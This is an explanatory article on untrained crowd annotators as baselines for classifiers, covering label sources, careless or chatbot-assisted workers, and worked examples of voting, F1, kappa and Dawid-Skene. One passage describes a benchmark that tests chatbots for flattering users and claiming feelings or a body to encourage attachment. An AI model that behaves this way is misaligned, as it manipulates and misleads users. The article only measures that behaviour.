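# Untrained human annotators as a baseline for machine classifiers

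## What an untrained human baseline is

An untrained human baseline is the score that people with no professional training in a task get on it, used for comparison with a machine classifier's score. Researchers give both the same items, such as hotel reviews, online comments, or photographs with a question attached, and check both sets of answers against the same labels. The people are often crowd workers, members of the public who do small paid jobs through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Claims that a system is "near human" or "superhuman" at a task often rest on this kind of comparison.

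In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) report a typical untrained human baseline. They trained a text classifier to recognise personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and used 8,000 comments to measure how reliably the classifier and a single crowd worker each ranked attacks above harmless remarks. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 97.2 and the worker 88.5.

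The classifier's lead disappeared when the researchers pooled the answers of enough workers on each comment. Three workers together scored 95.5, five matched the classifier at 97.1, and ten beat it with 98.5. Someone who hears only that the model "beat humans" can't tell whether it beat one worker or a pooled group. They also wouldn't know that the right answers came from ten other crowd workers, not from Wikipedia's moderators or the people who received the comments.

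A human baseline also depends on the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 vision-language models (systems that answer questions about images) and a group of people on the same 960 questions. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the models did better. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only 6 models did better. Most benchmark reports leave out details like these.

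### Three roles for the same people

People in such a study can provide the score that the model has to beat. Kang's participants did only this, because the benchmarks already included the correct answers.

People can also supply the reference labels, which are the answers treated as correct. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, asked 321 American adults how distressed the writers of 1,198 Reddit posts were. They scored language models against the combined judgement of participants from the writer's community, such as fathers, veterans or non-binary people.

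Untrained annotators can also be the workers whom the model might replace. The comparison then tests whether a model's labels would serve as well as theirs when a large number of items need labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human labels with a language model's for finding hate speech on TikTok. A replacement only has to be good enough for the job, and some jobs tolerate errors. Wulczyn and his colleagues wanted to estimate how common attacks were among 63 million comments, far more than they could pay people to read. They set their classifier so that its false alarms and misses cancelled out, which gave about the right total even though only 63% of the comments it flagged were attacks. But a moderator who deleted the flagged comments would be wrong more than a third of the time.

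One group often holds two of these roles at once, and the Wikipedia workers held all three. For each comment, the researchers randomly split 20 workers' answers. They used ten to determine the correct label and up to ten others as predictions to compare with the model's. The model was trained on answers from the same workforce and was meant to stand in for it. This design is reasonable for testing a stand-in, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the whole crowd shares, because a model that copies the mistake is scored as correct. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of a personal attack may differ from that of Wikipedia's editors.

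Aquilina and colleagues used separate groups for the reference and the baseline. Community members set the reference, and outsiders judged the same posts without knowing where they came from. The outsiders overestimated distress on 18% of posts and underestimated it on 19%, so their errors roughly balanced. The errors of the open-weight language models in the study (those whose parameters anyone can download) were mostly overestimates. Without the outsiders' judgments, a reader might have guessed that any stranger would overestimate distress as the models did.

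### What counts as the right answer

"Accuracy" is the share of answers that match the reference label, and its meaning depends on where that label came from.

Some labels are recorded facts. O'Connor (2025), in *Annotations and tasks*, calls them "natural annotations", information about a text that one can retrieve automatically. For example, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) used summaries that people had written before language models came into wide use, and others generated with ChatGPT and GPT-4, so nobody had to judge which were human. Accuracy against such a record measures how often an answer is correct, so a model can outscore every person, and a whole crowd can be wrong. The team had no such record for the new summaries it wanted to classify, so it looked for indirect support for its detector's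 results. The detector marked as machine-written 55% of the summaries where the worker had copied text and 9% of those where the worker had not.

Other labels are expert judgements, so accuracy means agreement with an expert. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) used expert labels as the reference in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, the early landmark study of crowd labels. They took five language tasks that already had expert labels, had ten Mechanical Turk workers label every item, and judged the workers' labels against the experts'.

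One task was to rate the emotions in news headlines. A single worker's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.42 on average (1 would be a perfect match), while a single expert's correlated with the other experts' at 0.58. Averaging the ratings of four workers raised the correlation to 0.59, and averaging ten raised it to 0.67. Fear was the only emotion for which the average of ten workers stayed below a single expert. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the vote of ten workers matched the expert label 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such items.

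The workers' answers also exposed an error in the expert labels. When asked which sense of "president" a passage used, the crowd differed from the expert label on only one of 177 examples. That sentence was about the Egyptian president, but the expert label gave the sense as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed with the label, and their answer counted as a mistake until somebody fixed it.

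Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, credit this work with driving the wide use of crowd labels in training data and benchmarks. The work supports pooling labels from several workers. On the headlines, a single worker was clearly worse than a single expert, and Snow's team had picked tasks they expected non-experts to manage. The result therefore gives little support to a study that relies on one worker's labels for a hard task.

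When no expert labels exist, researchers use the crowd's aggregate label instead, usually a majority vote. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) call this a "silver label" in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, in contrast to a "gold label", which often comes from an expert. Accuracy against a silver label measures how well a model or person predicts the collective answer of such a group. A model that beats a single worker on this measure predicts the consensus better than one member of the crowd does, which is useful but doesn't show that the model is more correct than the crowd.

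The choice of annotators can also change whether a classifier's answer counts as correct. In one of the Reddit posts, a father describes how his autistic three-year-old daughter woke her twin brother with a toy hammer so that his screams would fetch their parents. He was impressed, and terrified at the implications. Fathers rated the distress in the post as moderate or worse, while outsiders and the language model both labeled it as showing none. The model's answer is therefore correct if outsiders set the label, but not if fathers do.

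### Who counts as untrained

Snow's workers got a short description of the task, with examples where possible, before starting. Wulczyn's workers first had to answer at least seven of ten test questions correctly, but this test removed only about the worst 2% of them.

Aquilina's participants went through much more training and screening. They read definitions of each level of distress and labelled ten practice posts. Anyone who disagreed with the reference answers on more than three could not continue. Each batch of 30 posts contained three attention checks, which told the participant which label to pick. The website also flagged people who selected and copied text, a possible sign that they were consulting a chatbot. At the screening stage, it flagged 38% of those who began the study.

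Some baselines use "untrained" even more loosely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) takes its human score from "fact checkers" on Prolific, a pre-qualified pool with experience in evaluating and testing AI models. These workers may have no professional training in the tasks, but they are not a sample of the general public.

Each filter changes whom the baseline describes. Removing people who do not read the items seems harmless, but removing people who disagree with the others is riskier. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* dropped two of its eight candidate annotators, one for failing the attention checks and another, who had passed them, for agreeing too rarely with the rest about whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. The second person may have misunderstood the question or may have seen the comments differently. Either way, the remaining six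 will appear to agree more than the original eight.

### Cheap labour and careless labour

Researchers were first drawn to untrained annotators in large part because they were cheap. Snow and colleagues paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels, about a tenth of a cent each, and one batch of 300 ratings came back in under 11 minutes. Careful work now costs far more. Aquilina's team paid $10 an hour and spent $4,197 in all, or about 44 cents for each of the 9,587 judgements they kept. Experts remain harder to get, and researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said that money and time kept them from using experts regularly.

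Sometimes, though, untrained people are the right annotators, rather than a cheaper substitute for experts. The study of Reddit posts was about how fathers and veterans read posts by others in their own group, so they were the right people to rate the posts, even though a clinician could have done it.

How careless crowd workers are depends heavily on the task. In *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, Eickhoff and de Vries inspected samples of work from 2010 by hand. They judged 38% of workers to be cheating on a routine task, deciding whether a web page fit a search query, but only 2% on an unfamiliar one, rating web pages for their suitability for children and filling in a short survey. Mixing in questions with known answers reduced the 38% to 29%, and varying the pages and queries reduced it further. Raising the required approval rate for workers from 95% to 99% had almost no effect.

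*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) supports that last finding. It used Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates of at least 98%, and still found several prolific ones labelling posts without reading them. The paper suggests that bad workers keep their good ratings because many employers on the site are afraid to reject bad work, since workers can retaliate on review platforms.

A newer problem is that some crowd workers use chatbots to do the task. In a second experiment in July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 28% of workers used a language model to write a summary when nothing discouraged them. The estimate fell to 16% when the instructions forbade it and the source text appeared as an image. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced free text reported seeing machine-written answers. Both studies concern writing, and a worker who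 only has to click a button probably gains less from a chatbot. But if workers paste the items into one, the human baseline partly measures the chatbot's performance.

When untrained workers provide the human baseline, careless ones lower the human score and make the model look better by comparison, unless the study pools enough workers to outvote them. If the crowd instead supplies the reference labels, enough careless workers will make some of those labels wrong, and even a perfect model will lose points.

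### Error and disagreement

Two people can also label an item differently while both paying full attention. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) count a label as an error if the reason given for it is invalid, and they use the term "human label variation" for different labels that have valid reasons.

One test of the distinction used 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations again, without names, and said which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had chosen it still thought their own explanation made sense.

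One pair of sentences was hard to label. The first said that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction but later withdrew the label, although two of the other annotators found the explanation acceptable.

At least one error was found in 37.6% of the pairs, even though the annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the paper's authors. Removing the errors lowered the average number of accepted labels per pair from about 1.8 to 1.5, so some disagreement remained. The team had chosen sentences already known to divide people, so the rates would be lower on easier material.

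Researchers used to treat such disagreement as noise and remove it by majority vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces the shift towards treating disagreement as information about the items and the people labelling them. However, *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that mistakes and real differences of opinion occur in the same data, so a method that preserves all disagreement also preserves the mistakes.

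The cause of an annotation problem matters in practice for a human baseline. Harvey and her co-authors separate error, where the annotator did not follow the instructions, from four other problems, including ambiguity, subjectivity and identity. Ambiguity means the instructions do not settle the answer, and clearer ones might raise the human score. Subjectivity means the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs, so a low score against the majority may show only that people differ. Identity means the wrong kind of annotator did the work, as when an AI answers in place of the people whose preferences the researchers wanted.

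Impossibility means that the item does not contain enough information for anyone to decide. Some questions in Kang's study, about small details in large images, came close to this. Even with unlimited time, people got only 60.6% right, where guessing would give 50%. Kang and colleagues suspect that the details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. If so, a model that outscores people on these questions does so partly because of the display's limits.

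A score alone does not separate these causes. When the majority sets the label, a worker who dissents for a good reason loses as much as one who clicked at random, and the single Wikipedia worker's score of 88.5 includes both kinds of disagreement. One inexpensive check is to give the same person the same item again some weeks later. Someone who repeats the unusual answer probably means it, while someone who switches may have made a mistake the first time. Few researchers report doing this. Harvey and her co-authors cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics, of which 56 reported such a test.

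## How votes, averages and agreement tables are computed

An invented example with ten online comments shows most of the arithmetic behind a human baseline. Comments 1 to 3 are insults and the other seven are harmless, so the base rate of insults is 30%. Three untrained annotators and a model each label every comment as an insult or not.

| | Comments marked as insults | Correct answers out of 10 |
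|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 7 |
| Annotator B | 1, 3, 6 | 8 |
| Annotator C | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 |
| Majority vote | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| Model | 1 | 8 |

The average annotator has an accuracy of 0.733, the model 0.8 and the majority vote 0.9. At least two of the three annotators said yes to comments 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the vote is wrong only on comment 4. As with the Wikipedia comments, the model is more accurate than a single annotator is on average, but less accurate than a group of annotators.

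But the model found only one of the three insults. A program that always answered no would find none of them and still score 0.7, slightly below the average annotator's score.

### Scores that count the rare class

Precision and recall measure two different kinds of error. Precision is the share of comments marked as insults that really are insults. Recall is the share of real insults that the annotator or model marked. The model marked one of the three real insults and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3. Annotator A marked four comments, two of them real insults, so A's precision is 0.5 and recall is 2/3.

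F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is closer to the lower of the two. The model's F1 for insults is 0.5 and annotator A's is 0.571.

The F1 for harmless comments is calculated the same way, with "harmless" as the class to find. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so the three insults together count as much as the seven harmless comments.

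| | Accuracy | F1, insults | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 0.700 | 0.571 | 0.769 | 0.670 |
| Annotator B | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.857 | 0.762 |
| Annotator C | 0.700 | 0.571 | 0.769 | 0.670 |
| Average annotator | 0.733 | 0.603 | 0.799 | 0.701 |
| Majority vote | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.890 |
| Model | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.688 |
| Always no | 0.700 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.412 |

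When the same answers are scored by macro-F1, the model drops just below the average annotator, 0.688 against 0.701. Each annotator found two insults but also labeled one or two harmless comments as insults. The model missed two insults but didn't mislabel any harmless comments. Whether it did better or worse than a person depends on which mistake is worse, which neither score measures.

Researchers often give little reason for choosing one such score over another. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, collected typical justifications for macro-F1, such as "the labels are imbalanced", which don't explain how the score handles the imbalance. Macro-F1 treats classes less equally than its users tend to assume, because precision for one class depends on how common the other classes are.

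If the example's test set had 70 harmless comments instead of seven, and the annotators and the model kept making mistakes at the same rates, Annotator A would have 20 false alarms instead of two. The average annotator's macro-F1 would fall to 0.526, while the model's would rise to 0.743 because it has no false alarms. The model therefore scores slightly below the average annotator when 30% of comments are insults, but well above when 4% are.

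Macro recall, the average of the recall for each class, would stay the same in both test sets, at 0.714 for the average annotator and 0.667 for the model. Opitz considers it a good choice for this reason.

A second formula is also called macro-F1. It averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. With this formula, the model again scores higher on the ten comments, at 0.762 against 0.706 for the average annotator.

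Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that this second version is never lower than the first and can be as much as 0.5 higher. The gap is large for classifiers whose errors are mostly of one kind, such as a model that misses insults but never raises a false alarm. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, as in the table above, and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. The choice of formula could account for a model's entire lead over people when that lead is only a point or two of macro-F1.

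### Micro and macro, over classes and over people

Macro-F1 is an average over classes. *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) explains that a macro average gives every class the same weight, however rare it is, while a micro average pools the decisions from all classes and gives every document the same weight. If each item has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy. The model has a micro-F1 of 0.8.

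Human baseline scores can be averaged over annotators as well as over classes. The terms "macro" and "micro" are used for both, so a paper that reports a "macro average" of human performance may mean either.

In the ten-comment example, pooling all judgements gives the same accuracy as averaging per annotator, because everyone labelled every comment. On crowd-work sites, people stop when they like, so they label different numbers of items and the two averages can differ. Suppose one annotator labels 80 items and gets 60% right, while two others label 10 items each and get 90% right. The pooled accuracy is (48 + 9 + 9) / 100 = 0.66, and the per-annotator average is (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.80. A model with an accuracy of 0.72 is above the pooled human baseline but below the per-annotator one.

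The pooled average measures the quality of the labels that a project would actually receive from these workers, so it suits a study of whether a model could replace them. The per-annotator average estimates how well a person drawn from the group would do. It is less reliable because two of its three numbers are based on ten items each, and one more mistake by either of those people would lower the average by more than three points. Neither average accounts for the possibility that the two careful workers happened to get easy items.

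Real workloads can be far more uneven than this. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) uses 43,161 labels from 294 players of Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark what the phrases in a text refer to. The median player labelled 13 items and the busiest labelled 3,395.

In that data, a few skilled players did most of the annotation and many weaker ones did the rest. Pooling would therefore raise the human score there, whereas it lowers the score in the invented example. Readers can't tell which way pooling shifts the score without knowing which annotators did the most.

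### When a vote beats the voters

Majority voting works because people's mistakes can cancel out. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The vote is correct in either case, so its accuracy is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. With five such annotators, the vote's accuracy is 0.837.

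By the same calculation, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is less accurate than the individual annotators when each is right less than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, a vote of three is right 42.5% of the time and a vote of five 40.7%. This would happen with material that misleads most people.

A crowd can have a respectable average accuracy even if most of its members get the same items wrong. If the average is 0.7, each person might be right on a random 70% of items, or everyone might be right on the same 70% and wrong on the rest. In the second case, the vote scores 0.7 however many people take part. Most real crowds fall somewhere between, so voting improves their accuracy less than the formula predicts.

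The vote on these ten comments happened to be right 90% of the time, while three annotators with accuracies of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 and unrelated mistakes would be expected to produce a vote that is right about 83% of the time. Each annotator missed a different insult, so the other two outvoted the mistake. Comment 4 was the only one that two annotators got wrong.

Annotators can make the same mistakes without talking to one another. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (Herde, Huseljic and Sick, 2023) illustrates this with eight people labelling a photograph of a jaguar. Most of them say leopard, because the two cats look alike, so the majority vote is wrong. If a few of the eight are zoologists, the laypeople outvote them. Adding annotators therefore does not always make a human baseline stronger.

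Besides the majority rule, studies of fake reviews have used a rule that labels an item positive if at least one annotator says yes. On the ten comments, this rule would mark comments 1 to 7 as insults, which catches every insult but gives an accuracy of only 0.6.

Using the majority vote as the reference label can also change whether the model or the average annotator scores higher. Scored against the vote, the annotators have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, an average of 0.767, and the model's accuracy falls to 0.7. The model now trails the average annotator by about seven points, though it led by about seven when scored against the true answers.

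Part of this comes from comment 4, where the model's correct label is scored as an error. The annotators also have an advantage because each cast one of the three votes that determined the reference label. Studies can remove this advantage by leaving out each annotator in turn and scoring both that annotator and the model against the others.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. The usual alternative is a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to reconcile patient histories taken by several doctors. It estimates how common each class is and, for each annotator, how often they give each label to items of each true class. It then uses these estimates to calculate the probability of each label for each item.

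Annotators' error rates can be estimated without knowing the correct labels. One common procedure starts by treating the majority vote as correct and measures each annotator's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probable label of every item, measures the error rates again against the new labels, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the method overrules a two-to-one vote. One item in five is truly positive. The first annotator says yes to 75% of positive items and 40% of negative ones, the second to 65% and 30%, and the third to 90% and 20%. The first two say yes to an item and the third says no.

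- If the item is positive, the probability of the whole pattern is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975.
- If it is negative, the probability is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives a probability of only 0.11 that the item is positive. The probability is low because the two people who said yes raise many false alarms, the third rarely misses a positive item, and positive items are uncommon.

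An annotator who clicks without reading does not affect the result of this calculation. If an annotator says yes to 90% of items whatever the truth, a yes from them multiplies both products by 0.9 and leaves their ratio unchanged, whereas a majority vote would count that yes in full.

Spammers can be hard to spot from accuracy alone. In Phrase Detectives, seven players who had confessed to spamming chose the most common class almost every time, yet their median accuracy was still 0.55.

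The weighting helps more with some crowds than with others. On the Phrase Detectives data, Paun and colleagues found that the Dawid-Skene model matched the expert labels on 94% of items, against 88% for the majority vote. The gap in macro-F1 was wider, at 0.87 against 0.73, because the majority vote often missed the rarer classes.

The method helped much less on three of the data sets that Snow's team had collected from Mechanical Turk. It raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.92 on one and made no difference on the other two, where a plain vote already had an accuracy of 0.94 and 0.99. Most of those workers were good, so a plain vote lost little by weighting their answers equally.

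Like voting, Dawid and Skene's model can infer the wrong label when most annotators share a misconception, because it assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. It can also fail if too many annotators give wrong answers on purpose, though Passonneau and Carpenter saw no sign of that in any data they had collected.

### Agreement tables and chance

When there is no reference label, researchers often use agreement between raters instead. An agreement table gives the share of items on which each pair of raters chose the same label. The table below covers the ten comments and includes the program that always outputs "no" as an extra rater.

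| | A | B | C | Model | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | – | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Annotator B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Annotator C | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The three pairs of annotators agree on 0.533 of the comments on average. The model agrees with the annotators on 0.667, and the program that always answers no agrees with them on 0.633. The annotators answer no to most comments, so a classifier can agree with them more than they agree with one another just by answering no often.

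Chance-corrected agreement is meant to remove this effect. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach if each gave out their own mix of labels at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotator A says yes to 40% of comments and annotator B to 30%. By chance, they would both say yes 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time and both say no 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, so they would agree on 54% of comments. They agree on 50%, so their kappa is (0.5 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or −0.09. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

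The three annotator pairs have kappas of −0.09, 0.17 and −0.09, which average about zero. The model's average kappa with the annotators is 0.17. The program that always says no has a kappa of exactly 0 with each annotator, so kappa shows that it agrees with them no more than chance would predict, which plain agreement did not show.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same formula to the whole group at once. It calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, so who gave which label doesn't matter. The three annotators said yes 11 times out of 30, which gives a chance agreement of (11/30)² + (19/30)² = 0.536 and an alpha of −0.005. Krippendorff's own version includes a small-sample correction that raises alpha to 0.029. Alpha is popular for crowd work partly because it works with missing labels and any number of raters.

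By either measure, these annotators agree no better than chance, yet their majority vote is 90% right. Each annotator missed a different insult, and their false alarms were mostly on different comments. Such scattered errors lower agreement, but the other annotators usually outvote them. A low alpha is therefore a poor reason to throw out a crowd's combined labels.

The reverse also holds, since people who make the same mistake agree with each other. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would have a chance-corrected agreement of 100%.

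Their own data show the gap between agreement and label quality on a real task, choosing the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Trained students had reached an alpha below 0.5 for 20 of the 45 words examined. The researchers then collected 20 to 25 crowd labels per sentence and applied the Dawid-Skene model. For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with a probability above 0.99. Those probabilities are probably too high because the model assumes independent errors, but they suggest that many weak labels can be combined into a good one.

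Kappa also depends heavily on the base rate. Two annotators who are each right on 90% of positive items and 90% of negative ones, with independent mistakes, agree on 82% of items whatever the base rate. If half the items are positive, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.64. If 5% are positive, both annotators label most items negative, so chance agreement rises to 0.76 and kappa drops to 0.25, even though the annotators are just as good as before. So a kappa from a data set with rare positives is not comparable with one from a balanced data set, and a fixed pass mark for kappa makes little sense.

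In a more extreme case from Passonneau and Carpenter, one label makes up 95% of the data and two annotators agree 90% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.905, and kappa is −0.053. Passonneau and Carpenter describe the annotators as 90% accurate, but the calculation uses 90% as the rate at which the two annotators agree with each other.

The negative value does contain some information. If two people each mark 5% of the items and disagree on 10%, they have marked no items in common. They agree only on items that neither marked, and the rare class that they never agree on is often the one the study is about.

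### Two agreement tables from 2026

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in AI agents' work on scientific problems, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence. Three experts in the field checked the labels in 25 of the agents' logs. The first two experts agreed on 92.1% of 542 step labels, but their kappa was −0.014.

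The published percentages are consistent with the first expert rejecting 39 labels and the second rejecting four others. They would then disagree on 43 of the 542 labels and agree on 92.1%. Two people with those rejection rates would agree on 92.2% by chance, which gives the reported kappa.

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the large share of correct labels. They also report an adjusted kappa, called PABAK, of 0.841 for this pair. With two possible answers, PABAK is twice the plain agreement minus one, so it adds no evidence beyond the 92.1% agreement.

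Because the labels are so skewed, there is little room for agreement above chance, which is what kappa measures. Both experts accepted the great majority of labels, which is decent evidence that most were acceptable. But they apparently did not agree on a single faulty label, so their checks provide very little evidence of whether they could recognise a fault. A joint review of the 43 disputed labels could have shown whether the first expert was too strict or the second too lenient.

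The comparison with the model is harder to defend. The experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels and with the model on 95.7%, averaged over all three experts and including the labels for links between steps. The paper takes this as a sign that the model's labels are within the range of expert judgement.

However, the experts were checking labels that the model had already assigned, and "agreement with the model" seems to be the share they accepted. The model is therefore treated as a rater who accepts every label, much like the program that always answers no. If two experts reject different labels, they disagree with each other on all of those labels, while each disagrees with the model only on the ones they rejected themselves. The model will then agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other, whether its labels are good or just hard to fault.

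*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chatbot behaviour, used a sounder design. It tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether each reply broke a given rule. To check its judgements, six people labelled 90 replies using the same written rules. They worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled 30 replies independently.

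| | Comparisons | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two people in each pair | 90 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Between the judge and each person | 180 | 86.7% | 0.71 |

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.54, so yes and no answers were fairly evenly mixed. A judge that always gave the same answer would have a kappa of 0, far below these results. This judge's answers track people's answers, and Huang and colleagues have good grounds for calling it about as consistent with people as people are with each other.

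With only 30 replies per pair, a single reply changes a pair's agreement by 3.3 percentage points. The pairs' kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, a difference of four replies. A gap of 0.05 between the judge and the humans could easily be due to chance, and chance could also explain why the gap wasn't larger.

The team ran a second check on 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, and found a larger gap between how often people agreed with each other and how often the judge agreed with them. The two people in a pair agreed on 86.7% of replies, with a kappa of 0.73, while the judge agreed with them on 82.2%, with a kappa of 0.65. Two other language models did worse as judges, with kappas of 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. Part of the difference between models may be due to the wording of the rules, which the researchers had revised until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading.

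The judge's shortfall also varied by behavior. On made-up personal details, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body or a hobby, the judge agreed with people 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. On whether a reply flattered the user, people agreed with each other on 90% of replies but with the judge on only 70%.

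## Spotting fake hotel reviews

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid people to invent reviews of Chicago hotels, so they could be sure those reviews were fake. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, they compared a text classifier with three people at telling the fakes from real reviews. The classifier was right almost 90% of the time, and the best of the three people was right 62% of the time.

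### Collecting the reviews

The fake reviews came from 400 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, who each wrote one for a dollar. Each worker received the name and website of one of 20 popular hotels. They had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, flattering review that seemed to come from a customer.

The truthful reviews came from TripAdvisor and covered the same 20 hotels. The team started with 6,977 reviews and kept only five-star ones in English with at least 150 characters. It also dropped 1,607 reviews by first-time authors, who seemed more likely to be posting fakes. From the remaining 2,124, it picked 400 of similar length to the paid ones. Nobody checked that these 400 reviews were honest, so labeling them truthful is a reasonable presumption, whereas the paid reviews are known to be fake.

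### Three students and two combined judges

The team first hired Mechanical Turk workers as judges, but some of them seemed to answer at random. It then turned to three unpaid undergraduate volunteers. They read 160 of the 800 reviews, all 40 for each of four hotels, and half of the 160 were fake.

The researchers also combined the three students' answers into a "majority" judge and a "skeptic" judge, which labels a review deceptive if any student did.

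| | Called deceptive, of 160 | Accuracy | Precision, deceptive | Recall, deceptive | Precision, truthful | Recall, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 39 | 61.9% | 74.4% | 36.3% | 57.9% | 87.5% |
| Judge 2 | 19 | 56.9% | 78.9% | 18.8% | 53.9% | 95.0% |
| Judge 3 | 53 | 53.1% | 54.7% | 36.3% | 52.3% | 70.0% |
| Majority | 25 | 58.1% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 54.8% | 92.5% |
| Skeptic | 81 | 60.6% | 60.5% | 61.3% | 60.8% | 60.0% |

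Only Judge 1 clearly did better than guessing. Someone flipping a coin would score at least as far from 50% as Judge 2 did about one time in ten, and at least as far as Judge 3 did about half the time. The students also hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected agreement score for more than two raters, was 0.11.

All three judges called most of the reviews truthful, although half were fake. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias, and it is common in studies of lie detection. Judge 2 showed the strongest bias and flagged only 19 reviews as fake, but was right about 15 of them.

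Accuracy mixes up how well a judge can tell the two kinds of review apart with how willing the judge is to say "fake". A measure called d′ ("d-prime") separates the two:

d′ = z(share of fakes flagged) − z(share of truthful reviews flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A judge who can't tell fake reviews from real ones has a d′ of 0, however often they say "fake". Calculated from the published rates, d′ is 0.80 for Judge 1, 0.76 for Judge 2 and 0.17 for Judge 3. So the first two students were about equally good at telling the reviews apart, and the five-point gap in their accuracy comes almost entirely from Judge 2's reluctance to call reviews fake.

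### Why the vote hardly helped

The majority judge scored 58.1%, less than a percentage point above the students' average of 57.3%. The published figures are detailed enough to work out how the votes were split.

| Students who said "deceptive" | Fake reviews | Truthful reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 48 |
| One | 30 | 26 |
| Two | 14 | 6 |
| All three | 5 | 0 |

The students' flags were informative, since every review that all three flagged was fake. But 61 of the 80 fakes got fewer than two flags, so they counted as truthful under the majority rule.

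The students mostly erred by judging fake reviews truthful, so voting did little to correct their mistakes. The average student flagged about 30% of the fakes and 16% of the truthful reviews. If 25 people had those rates and made unrelated mistakes, a majority would flag only about 2% of the fakes, and the vote would be 51% accurate, which is worse than a typical member. Lowering the threshold to six flags would raise accuracy to about 80%.

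The skeptic rule lowers the threshold in this way. It caught 49 fakes instead of 19, but it also mislabeled 32 honest reviews instead of 6, so accuracy rose by only 2.5 points and stayed below Judge 1's. No rule for combining the three judges' answers could help much, because the judges had little ability to spot fakes.

A bigger panel might not reach 80% either, because people tend to rely on the same misleading cues and their mistakes are probably related. Setting the threshold for calling a review fake would also require labelled examples or a good estimate of how many reviews are fake. Ott and colleagues report that telling judges in advance what proportion of reviews are fake can reduce truth bias but leaves accuracy about the same.

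### The classifier's head start

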